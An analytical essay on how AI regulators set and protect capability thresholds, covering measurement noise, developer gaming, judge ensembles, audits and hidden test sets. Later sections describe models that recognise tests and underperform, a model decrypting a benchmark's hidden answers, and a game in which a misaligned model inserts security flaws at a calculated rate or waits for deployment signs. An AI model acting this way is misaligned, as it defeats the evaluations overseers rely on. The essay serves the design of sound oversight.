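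OpenAI sometimes applies a capability level to a model before it is sure that the model has reached it. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, according to that model's system card. It went further with Astra, announcing on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities, based on internal tests and expert assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then expanded its safety testing, slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

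OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the company's evidence preliminary on 18 August. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Waiting to conclude that Astra met the threshold would have delayed the precautions by more than three weeks.

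This was a sensible way to act on incomplete evidence, but we can't infer from a single confirmed case how often OpenAI's precautions are false alarms. The phrase "cannot rule out" also doesn't specify a probability. In the running example, someone who can't rule out danger at the 5% level would restrict models that score 1.58 or more, while at the 1% level the restrictions would start at 1.20.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). New evidence about what models can do is a good reason to recalibrate, but a developer that revises its thresholds after seeing a model's results could also revise them to suit the model. If it classified the model under both the old and new definitions, outsiders could see whether the revision changed the classification.

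Version 3.0 of Anthropic's equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026. Anthropic now relies on published roadmaps and risk reports, and has dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Crossing a threshold therefore has weaker consequences, which by Frankel and Kartik's argument gives a developer less reason to game the tests, but the threshold also gives less protection when a model really is dangerous.

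Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on where a developer sets a threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but judged that it hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold. The two findings are consistent because CB-2 concerns the ability to replace scarce experts, which is different from giving significant help. However, a model in that position might need only a small improvement to cross the threshold.

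### When a test draws out too little

The calculations so far assume that a test's errors average zero. They don't if there is under-elicitation, where a test consistently draws out less than a model can do, for example because the testers gave the model unsuitable software or too little time. A safety margin based on the variation between runs won't allow for this shortfall.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, show how large such a shortfall can be. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps in view.

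Both scores are valid. The foundation uses the 62.7% to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But if the benchmark measured a dangerous skill and the ceiling were 80%, the lower score would be badly misleading, because an attacker could use the better software. Even the 99.9% is only what the model achieved with one harness, although another harness could hardly improve on it.

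If every model's score fell short of its capability by the same amount, testers could measure the gap on a few models and add it to the other scores. But the gap probably grows with capability. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that some techniques for improving a trained model work better on larger models. Suppose the test in the running example draws out only 80% of each model's capability, so that M = 0.8G + E. The pass line for a 5% tolerance would have to fall from 1.58 to about 1.26. A model that scored exactly 1.58 would have about a 14% chance of being dangerous.

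A rule-maker can discover that the first score is too low only if the second measure elicits more of the model's capability. If both measures use the same poor software, their scores will agree, and both will be too low.

Future techniques are harder to allow for because nobody can test them yet. Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as increasing its training compute by a factor of 5 to 20. They suggest that regulators could therefore lower a compute threshold by about a factor of ten as a safety margin. They didn't expect such improvements to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute, but they wrote this in 2024, before it was clear how much reasoning training could improve a model with relatively little extra compute.

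### Revising compute thresholds

When better methods make models more capable for the same compute, the threshold has to fall by more than the gain in capability. In the running example, compute has an error of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, so a 5% tolerance puts the threshold at 1.67. If every model then becomes 0.5 more capable at the same compute, the threshold has to drop by a full point, to 0.67, because each point of compute predicts only half a point of capability. If the threshold stays at 1.67, a model at that level has about a 17% chance of being dangerous.

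OpenAI can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but the EU's threshold is part of a law. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which changes limited parts of a law without passing a new one. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt such acts when the thresholds need to change to "reflect the state of the art", but the Commission largely decides for itself when that is. It may also add benchmarks and other indicators, and a Commission question-and-answer page mentions the possibility of additional thresholds.

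The European Commission has been slow to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission had not used its power to change it almost two years after the AI Act entered into force. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, but this helps only after it has identified them.

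One reason for delay may be that there are good arguments both for lowering the threshold and for raising it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. To keep covering models of the same capability, the threshold would have to halve every nine months, falling from 10^25 to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in three years. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, so a threshold that kept pace with those models would rise to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the same three years. The two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

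The choice depends on what the rule is for. A capability that was dangerous in 2024 is still dangerous in 2027 unless defences against it have improved. This favours a lower threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that defences may improve, so the pace of algorithmic progress is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. A lower threshold would also cover more start-ups and academic researchers, all of whom the regulator would have to supervise.

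Article 51(3) also mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to update the threshold. Heim and Koessler think this may reflect a misunderstanding. If chips become cheaper to use, more developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, which is a reason to reconsider how many developers the rule should cover. But a model trained with that amount is no more dangerous than before, so cheaper chips are not a reason to change the level of compute that indicates danger.

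### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator could avoid some of these revisions by tying the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which the regulator notes the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers every new model at least a tenth as large. Developers can plan around the threshold because it stays fixed for those three months.

Their median forecast for the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a total of 77 models by the end of 2026 and 117 by the end of 2027, later rising to the 165 mentioned earlier. Under the relative rule, the median holds steady at 14 to 16 new models a year. Narrowing the range to about a factor of three lowers that median to 6 to 8, and widening the range to a factor of about 30 raises it to 20 to 24.

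The actual numbers will probably vary more than the medians. For the factor-of-ten rule, the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35 models a year. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to past years, its median for 2021 was 9 models, but their data contained 19. All the past counts fell within the 90% intervals, which they consider strong support for the forecast. I find this less convincing because they fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023 and then checked it against 2020 to 2023.

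A stable workload would help a regulator, but a relative threshold can exempt a dangerous model merely because another developer has trained a larger one. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a planned model that needs 10^26 is covered. If a competitor then completes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 at the next update, and the planned model is no longer covered, although it would be just as capable.

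A relative threshold therefore suits a rule meant to find models with unprecedented abilities. A fixed threshold is better for a known danger, as long as the regulator lowers it when methods improve. Neither type solves the problem of distilled models. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold as they learn more about which models are risky.

### Why gaming defeats recalibration

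Recalibration uses past scores to predict how future scores will relate to capability. This works for random error, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, and for drift that is slow enough to measure between revisions. But once a rule rewards low scores, scores from before the rule are a poor guide, because nobody had a reason to lower them.

Collecting new data helps only partly. In the earlier case, only half of all developers lower their scores by 1. A rule-maker who compares the new scores with an ungamed second measure will find that the test's reliability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.67, because differences in gaming between developers add to the variation in scores. The new calibration is accurate and again puts the pass line at about 1.08, but it can't recover the lost information, so more of the dangerous models pass than before the gaming began. If developers can game the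 second measure too, the calibration will also be wrong.

The lower line also gives the honest developers a reason to start lowering their scores, since more of their models now fail. If they all lower them by 1, every model with an honest score under 2.08 will pass, including about 32% of the dangerous ones. The rule-maker could not have predicted this from the data used to set the line at 1.08, because half the developers were still honest when those data were collected. After another round of measurement, the rule-maker can move the line to 0.58 and bring the share of dangerous models that pass back to 9%, its level without gaming, at least until a developer finds a way to lower a score by more than 1.

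The move to 0.58 works because the shift is now uniform and predictable, which is the exception that Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis allows.

The EU's 30% tolerance for estimates of training compute could produce a shift of this kind. If every developer used the full tolerance to underreport, a model that used 10^25 FLOP would be reported at about 7.7 × 10^24. The Commission could correct for this exactly by lowering the threshold to that figure. But if only some developers underreported, the lower threshold would also cover honestly reported models that had used as little as 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

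## Using several measures together

Recalibration can only use the information a score already contains. To get more information, a rule-maker has to measure a model in several ways and then decide how to combine the results.

### Three ways to combine scores

A rule-maker can average the test scores and compare the average with a single threshold. It can instead set a separate threshold for each test and restrict a model if any score crosses its threshold, or only if all of them do.

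Under a ceiling, the "any" rule is harder to game because a developer has to keep every score down. It also raises more false alarms, because each extra test gives a harmless model another chance to score too high by luck. Suppose the running example has four tests, each with an independent error of 0.5 and a pass line of 1.58. The "any" rule passes about 0.03% of dangerous models, compared with 9% for a single test, but fails about 14% of harmless ones, compared with 5.9%. The "all" rule, which has the same effect as letting the developer report only the lowest score, stops fewer than 1% of harmless models but lets about 28% of dangerous ones through.

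When the threshold is a floor, the developer wants to cross it, so the effects of the two rules are reversed. If a regulator approves a model that passes any one of four safety benchmarks, the developer needs to inflate only one score. Requiring the model to pass all four is harder to game but rejects more models that are safe.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a formula for checks that can each reject a false claim. If check k detects it with probability s_k, and the checks are independent, the chance that it escapes all of them is

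(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_K).

Four checks that each detect half of all false claims together miss only about 6%, provided they miss claims independently of one another. If all four rely on the same sign, they miss the same claims, and together they still miss 50%.

### Averaging four tests

Averaging four independent errors halves their standard deviation, from 0.5 to 0.25. The reliability of the average is therefore 1/(1 + 0.0625), or about 0.94, compared with 0.8 for one test. The remaining uncertainty about a model's capability has a standard deviation of about 0.243, so the pass line for a 5% risk has to satisfy

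0.941c + 1.645 × 0.243 = 2,

which gives c ≈ 1.70. With honest scores, this is better than a single test in both respects. About 3% of dangerous models pass instead of 9%, and about 3% of harmless models fail instead of 6%.

Suppose that one manipulation, such as giving the model poor tools, lowers all four scores by 0.5. A model reported at 1.70 would have averaged 2.20 without the manipulation, so its expected capability is 0.941 × 2.20, or 2.07. That is above the danger level, and the model has about a 62% chance of being dangerous. With a single test, the same shift produced a 23% chance for a model reported at the line. Averaging reduced the noise, which justified a smaller safety margin, but the larger margin had also given some protection against gaming.

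The next table compares the three rules after adjusting their lines so that each lets about 3% of dangerous models pass when nobody games the tests. The last two columns show how many dangerous models pass under two kinds of gaming.

| Restrict a model if | Line | Harmless models that fail | All four scores lowered by 0.5 | One score lowered without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average crosses | 1.70 | 2.8% | 37% | 100% |
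| Any score crosses | 2.08 | 4.9% | 28% | 6% |
| All scores cross | 0.99 | 5.7% | 22% | 100% |

Averaging deals best with noise and worst with shared manipulation. The "any" rule raises more false alarms, but it is the only rule that still works when a developer fully controls one test. The "all" rule does best against shared manipulation, but only because its threshold is one point below the danger level. A developer who controls one score can defeat it entirely.

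Averaging also works badly when errors are rare and large. Suppose, as before, that one test in a hundred breaks down and gives a score of around −4. If a model with a capability of 2 takes four tests and one breaks down, its average falls to about 0.5, and it passes easily. The chance of at least one breakdown in four tests is about 4%, so averaging makes this kind of mistake four times as likely as with one test. A single breakdown would barely change the median of the four scores.

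### Different tests, different manipulations

Using several measures protects against gaming only if each needs its own manipulation and each manipulation takes a lot of effort. Suppose that lowering one test's score by s takes effort κs²/2. If the four tests need separate manipulations, the easiest way to lower the average by s is to lower every score by s, which takes four times the effort. A developer that could shift one test by 0.5 can then shift the average by only 0.25 with the same effort. A model reported at 1.70 would have about a 25% chance of being dangerous instead of 62%, and about 14% of dangerous models would pass instead of 37%.

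The 25% is still slightly higher than the 23% for a single test. Having to manipulate each test separately halves the shift a developer can achieve with the same resources, but averaging also halves the error that the safety margin is meant to cover. A rule-maker worried about gaming should therefore keep some of the margin that averaging appears to make unnecessary.

Manheim recommends diversification, which means adding measures that cover different parts of a goal, even if each is only loosely related to it. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school has an incentive to neglect science and art. Adding even a rough measure of those subjects reduces that incentive. But he warns against adding measures that people can exploit in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop cheating if they cheat on every test, and it may take up more class time.

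An AI model trained to refuse dangerous questions, or one that recognises a test, could score too low on biology, chemistry and virology quizzes alike, so the three quizzes may not work as separate measures. A trial in which people attempt a laboratory task with the model's help would be harder to manipulate in the same way, but it would cost much more.

Manheim treats combining measures into one number, or aggregation, as a separate choice. Aggregation can make gaming harder when the measures conflict, but the added complexity also makes it harder for the rule-maker to see how people might game the result. Publishing the separate scores alongside the average helps, because an average can hide one unusually low score.

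### What happens with AI judges

Researchers can't easily test these ideas on dangerous-capability thresholds, but they have tested them on reward models and other AI judges. A chatbot trained to score well with a judge will exploit the judge's errors whether or not anybody intends it to, so this training is a reasonable stand-in for gaming. High scores are favourable here, as they are when a rule sets a minimum score.

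Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used Gao and colleagues' method, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained an ensemble of five smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried combining the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest score is an "all must cross" rule, because the lowest score crosses a threshold only if every score does.

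Selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers with any of the three methods raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over selecting with a single reward model. The gain reached about 75% when a quarter of the training comparisons were deliberately mislabelled to imitate human disagreement. With those noisy labels, selecting hard enough on the average still lowered the gold score, but selecting with the other two methods did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving far from the original chatbot.

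Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then turned every language model into five reward models, which gave them 25 per size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different language models with ensembles whose members all came from the same one.

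Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from different original models. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the chatbot's ordinary ones. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five from the same original model and 90% with five from different ones. The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones, though, so it may have shared their errors. Ensembles also did better under a second judge without that training, but its ratings showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

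Some errors survived even in the more varied ensembles because their members made the same mistakes. A chatbot trained to be helpful began writing about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries became twice as long when models were trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy.

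Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for ensembles with no extra information about answers unlike their training data. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles built from one shared network with several output layers, but reward models that share most of a network will probably share more of their errors too, which can make exploitation worse.

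### How many independent opinions?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is φ, their number of effective votes is

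k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. By this formula, an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

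Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that the majority didn't choose. But the number of effective votes stayed between about 2 and 2.5 on two other sets of sentences and on a test of judging chatbot answers, so a few ambiguous sentences are less likely to explain the result.

The number of effective votes also determines how much averaging reduces noise. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimate that a panel of four AI judges was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. If the four tests in the running example overlapped that much, the right pass line would be 1.61, barely above the 1.58 for one test. A rule-maker who assumed the tests were independent and used 1.70 would accept a risk of about 8% at the line instead of 5%.

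Disagreement between judges can't reveal the part of the error they share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as they would if long answers really were that much better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Their own experiment used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. Averaging the five judges' scores considerably reduced the overstatement of quality, but chose only slightly better answers than single judges did. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average. The average picked a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. The model writing the answers was very weak, so this result is little guide to how often stronger systems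 would fail.

### Compute thresholds with capability tests

Training compute and capability tests fail in different ways, so combining them is more promising than combining two similar tests. Sandbagging lowers a model's test score but not its compute total, while distillation reduces the compute total without lowering the score. Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI, and Ansari all see compute as a way to pick out models for closer examination, not as a sufficient measure on its own.

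Screening by compute and then testing only the models above the threshold is an "all" rule. A model faces restrictions only if it exceeds both the compute and test thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one. In the running example, if the regulator tests only models whose compute score, with its error of 1, is above 2, about 41% of dangerous models escape restrictions, compared with 9% if it tests every model.

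The remedy is to set the compute threshold far lower than if compute were the only measure used to identify dangerous models. If the regulator tests every model with a compute score above 0, it avoids testing half of all models, but only about 10% of dangerous ones escape. Drift also does less harm when the threshold is low. After the drift of 0.5 considered earlier, a threshold of 0 would miss about 3% of dangerous models instead of 1%, whereas a threshold of 2 would miss 53%.

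One objection to a lower compute threshold is that it requires more tests, which costs more. A regulator could limit the cost by giving models just above the threshold a cheap automated test and saving expert trials for those that score well on it, although each added stage gives developers another cutoff to stay under. The regulator could also require a full evaluation whenever there is strong evidence of danger, regardless of the model's total compute.

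Monitoring models after release could supply some of that evidence. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or control how people run AI models, and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But he rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring would be most useful for catching dangerous models that got past the first two measures by accident.

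### Behavioural tests with inspection of a model's internals

A model that recognises tests is the hardest case for a set of behavioural measures, because that one ability lets it lower its score on all of them. If four behavioural tests miss such a model, a fifth probably will too. Inspecting the model's internals, the numbers its network computes as it works, might reveal signs that it has computed an answer it doesn't give. Such an inspection could be a poor measure of capability on its own and still catch, say, half of the models that the behavioural tests miss.

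This benefit depends on the two kinds of evidence being independent. The internal check must be trained on examples of hidden knowledge, and if these come from models that researchers trained to underperform, it may miss a model that learned to underperform in another way. A developer could also train away the signs it detects, deliberately or not. OpenAI's experiment with penalising deceptive reasoning suggests this risk, although it concerned written reasoning and not a network's internal numbers. Developers should therefore avoid training a model against the check they will later use to evaluate it.

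An outside evaluator would need much deeper access to run an internal check on a model than to ask it questions, and more expertise to interpret the results. Showing that a combined measure works can also take far more data than building it. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to calculate a guaranteed limit on their judges' error, but it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful limit would have needed about 100,000 pairs. Nobody has that many models with known hidden abilities, so for now a suspicious result from an internal check is a better reason to test a model further than to restrict it automatically.

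## Random and undisclosed testing

A developer that knows which tests its model will face, and how the results will count, can prepare for all of them. A regulator can make this harder by randomizing part of the process or keeping it secret.

### Four ways to hide a test

People often use "randomisation" for several methods that hide different things from developers. Suppose a regulator tests models for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. It could draw the questions at random from a large pool, or accept developers' own results and check a few at random. It could announce the biology and chemistry tests but not their weights or the pass mark. It could also wait for the results and then decide which ones to count.

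| Device | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test items | Which questions will come up | The developer and the model | Some models get harder questions than others |
| Random audits | Which cases the regulator will check | The developer, until after it has acted | Some honest developers bear the expense of an audit and others don't |
| Uncertain threshold or weights | How scores turn into a decision | The developer, and the regulator too if it draws them later | Equally dangerous models can get different results |
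| Criteria chosen afterwards | Which measures count | Everyone, until the results are in | The regulator can choose criteria to suit a result it wants |

Manheim judges such methods partly by their effects on fairness, simplicity and trust. Random weights make gaming less rewarding, but participants may find them complicated and unfair. They also make incentives depend on chance instead of on what matters most. Criteria chosen afterwards can be simple to understand, but feedback comes late, and the freedom to choose them can lead to corruption.

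A secret metric can also leak. Manheim warns that participants may persuade the people who run a system to reveal what it measures, and that they can often work this out from the rewards they receive. If the regulator makes a random draw only after developers have submitted their models, nobody can leak the result beforehand.

For criteria chosen afterwards, Manheim suggests fixing a list of measures in advance and letting an uninvolved third party decide only which to drop or reweight. Developers have less reason to game a measure if they know the regulator may drop it when it looks gamed.

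### How many cases to audit

Suppose that gaming a test is worth B to a developer. The regulator audits a share a of all cases, an audit exposes gaming with probability q, and a developer caught gaming pays a penalty F. Gaming then costs more than it gains, on average, if

a × q × F > B.

With a gain of 10, a penalty of 100 and a 50% chance of detection, the regulator has to audit more than 20% of cases. If a developer that is caught also loses the gain, just over 18% is enough.

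Audits alone can deter gaming only if q × F is greater than B. If the law caps the penalty at 30, the regulator in this example has to audit more than two-thirds of cases. If the cap is 15, even auditing every case isn't enough. The EU AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a 50% chance of detection, the largest possible fine would deter a big company only if gaming were worth less than 1.5% of its turnover, although damage to its reputation would add to the deterrent.

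Poor detection causes the same problem. Suppose an audit in the running example consists of one fresh test, and the regulator penalises any score that only 5% of honest developers' models would reach. If a developer has lowered its model's score from 2.08 to 1.58, the audit will catch it about 15% of the time. Honest developers already face a 5% risk of a penalty, so gaming adds about 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 100, gaming raises the expected penalty by about 9.7, which is less than the gain of 10 even if the regulator audits everyone. Inspecting the test logs and the software that the developer gave the model would probably expose more gaming than another test would.

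Random audits also show how common gaming is, because the audited cases are a fair sample of all cases. If the regulator checks only suspicious cases, it may catch more gaming per audit but can't tell how much occurs elsewhere. It could reasonably divide its budget between random and targeted audits.

### When to announce a test

A regulator may not be able to run enough audits to deter every developer. Suppose it can audit 11% of cases but needs to audit more than 20%. If it spreads the audits evenly, the expected penalty is 5.5 and every developer still gains from gaming. If it instead chooses half the developers by lot, tells them they were chosen, and audits 22% of their cases, their expected penalty is 11 and they no longer gain from gaming.

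Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that random periods of intense surveillance can be part of an optimal strategy for police who want to minimise crime. They note in a later version of the paper that police announce such crackdowns beforehand, for example by telling drivers which highways they will patrol more heavily. Some criminologists explain crackdowns as a bluff that makes people overestimate the risk of being caught, but the example above works even if everyone knows the true risk. Its drawback is that the other half of developers can game freely. That may be acceptable for speeding, but less so if a single dangerous model could do great harm.

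*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) applies similar reasoning to when schools should announce what an exam will cover. The answer depends on how hard students find learning and how much monitoring costs, and students who find learning hard need to know the exact requirements. Suppose a syllabus has ten topics, the exam covers two, and a student gains 10 for each topic they have learned that comes up. If the choice of topics is secret, each has a 20% chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 2. A student who finds the effort of learning a topic equivalent to losing 1 will learn all ten, but a student who finds it equivalent to losing 5 will learn none. If the school announces the two topics, both students will learn only those two.

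A safety benchmark that tests only a few of the many kinds of harmful request raises the same question. If developers can cheaply make a model refuse each kind, the regulator should keep secret which kinds it will test, so that developers work on all of them. If doing so is expensive and the reward for passing is small, secrecy could lead developers to work on none.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study uncertain weights. In their model, an employer wants an employee to put effort into two tasks, but only the employee knows which one is easier for them. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for each task, it can't get both kinds of employee to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. It can instead commit to a random draw between two pay schemes, each rewarding a different task more heavily. A risk-averse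 employee will then divide their effort more evenly to protect themselves against an unlucky draw.

The employer has to pay more to compensate for this risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is always better if the employee has no private information, if the employee isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks under the random scheme, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort. They also prove that random weights are better than any transparent contract under some conditions, for example when the employee only slightly prefers one task to the other. Having the employer choose the weights afterwards works in much the same way, because the employee still doesn't know them when dividing their effort.

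Their model uses pay that rises steadily with performance, but a pass line can make uncertainty matter even to a developer that is indifferent to risk. Suppose a model passes if its combined score on two tests is at or below the line. It scores 0.5 above the line on each test, and its developer can easily lower only the first score. If the tests have equal weight, lowering that score by 1 brings the average down to the line, and the model passes. If the regulator instead tosses a coin to decide which test gets 90% of the weight and which gets 10%, the same change lowers the combined score by either 0.9 or 0.1. The average reduction is still 0.5, but the model has only a 50% chance of passing. To be sure of passing, the developer would have to lower the first score by 5, or find a way to lower both by 0.5.

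These weights also lose much of the benefit of using two tests. In the running example, an equally weighted average of two tests has an error of about 0.35. With weights of 90% and 10%, the error is about 0.45, compared with 0.5 for a single test.

### Hidden test sets and leaks

In AI evaluation, the usual form of secrecy is a hidden test set. The evaluator keeps the questions or answers private, runs the model and reports a score. This prevents the developer from training on the hidden material, at least at first, but each reported score reveals a little about the answers.

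Suppose a developer has to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions on a subject it knows nothing about. It submits 1,000 sets of random answers and receives a score for each. It reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all the sets are slightly better than chance. It then takes a majority vote on each question. The errors in the individual sets mostly cancel out, and the final set of answers is about 79% correct on average. The developer has learned nothing about the subject and would still score 50% on new questions.

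Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's Ladder method limits this kind of leak by reporting a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. In the example, fewer than one in 1,000 sets of random answers would beat 50% by more than 5 points, so the developer would learn almost nothing. The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, works similarly. It compares a result on the developer's own data with the result on the hidden data. It reveals the hidden result, with some noise added, only when the two differ by more than a certain amount.

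Neither method helps if developers can see the questions. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's servers has to send the questions to the developer, which could record them. The evaluator therefore has to run the model on its own computers, treat the questions as public after one use, or trust the developer not to keep them. Manheim similarly argues that secret measures work better if the evaluator uses them once and then changes them.

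In 2025 and 2026, hiding or replacing questions wasn't always enough. Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted BrowseComp's hidden answers, and the contamination experiments described earlier raised models' scores even on questions they hadn't trained on. Manheim notes that in school exams, people who know the usual types of question have an advantage even when the questions are new. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* adds that useful benchmarks tend to leave more traces in public data, and a model could learn to recognise the benchmarks from those traces.

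Secrecy also makes it harder to find faulty questions. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro because it had access to their tasks. If an evaluator had kept similar tests private, outsiders might never have discovered how many of them rejected correct solutions. An evaluator can partly solve this by publishing old questions when it replaces them, though the faulty ones may already have affected decisions by then.

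### Why a random pass line doesn't cure noise

Regressional failure comes from random error in the score, so a random pass line makes it worse. In the running example, with a fixed line at 1.58, about 9% of dangerous models pass and about 6% of harmless ones fail. If the regulator instead drew a new line at random for each model, with an average of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the effect would be the same as doubling the variance of the test's error. About 15% of dangerous models would then pass and about 8% of harmless ones would fail.

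A random line might still be worthwhile if it prevented enough gaming. Suppose a developer can pay to lower its model's score by 0.5. With the fixed line, a model with an honest score of 2.08 would then pass instead of failing. With the random line, its chance of passing would rise only from 16% to 50%. No model's chance would rise by more than 38 percentage points, so no developer would pay to lower the score if doing so cost half as much as passing is worth.

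If gaming costs only a tenth of what passing is worth, however, the random line encourages it. Developers whose models have honest scores from about 1.0 to 2.7 gain from lowering them, because they can't be sure of passing or failing, whereas with the fixed line only those with scores between 1.58 and 2.08 gain. If every developer lowers its score by 0.5, about 36% of dangerous models pass, compared with 32% when the line is fixed and developers game only when they need to. The random line also spreads out the cluster of scores that might have revealed the gaming.

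Choosing questions at random can remove bias. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 questions, and a model can answer half of them. Its developer trains it to fail on 100 questions that have leaked. On a test of those 100, the model will score 0. If the evaluator instead draws 100 questions at random from the whole pool, only about ten will have leaked, and the model will score about 45% on average. The draw adds a standard error of about 5 points, which the evaluator can reduce by asking more questions. Random choice can't remove bias that affects the whole pool, such as questions that are poorly written or have little to do with real harm.

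Drawing new questions for each run can make selective reporting easier, though. If the questions stay the same, so does some of the error, which limits how much a developer can gain by retesting. With new questions, each run has a fresh chance of an unusually low score. The evaluator should therefore set the number of runs in advance and average the scores from all of them. When comparing several models, it should give them the same new questions so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison.

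### Models that recognise any test

These methods hide the details of a test, but not the fact that it is a test. If a model recognises tests in general, it can underperform on whatever questions come up, so drawing them at random won't help. An uncertain pass line won't help either, because the model can stay below it by failing every question.

Even then, a model's successes in testing establish a minimum for what it can do, as *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* points out. But a regulator needs to know the maximum before it treats a model as safe, and those successes don't establish that.

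The paper also has a longer version of its game in which a misaligned model can't tell tests from real use. Instead of one test, the model faces 1,000 and then, if it passes them all, 10,000 real programming tasks. It gains from each security flaw it writes in a real task, but a single flaw in a test will prevent its release. If it writes a flaw with probability p each time, its expected gain is

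(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p.

This is highest when p is 1/1,001. The model then has about a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it writes about ten flaws on average. So making tests indistinguishable from real use would catch most such models and limit the harm from the rest.

But the same paper shows that this protection can disappear if real tasks sometimes contain signs that could never appear in a test. If these signs are common enough, the model's best policy may be to behave well until it sees one. A model that follows this policy will pass every test, so adding more tests won't help.

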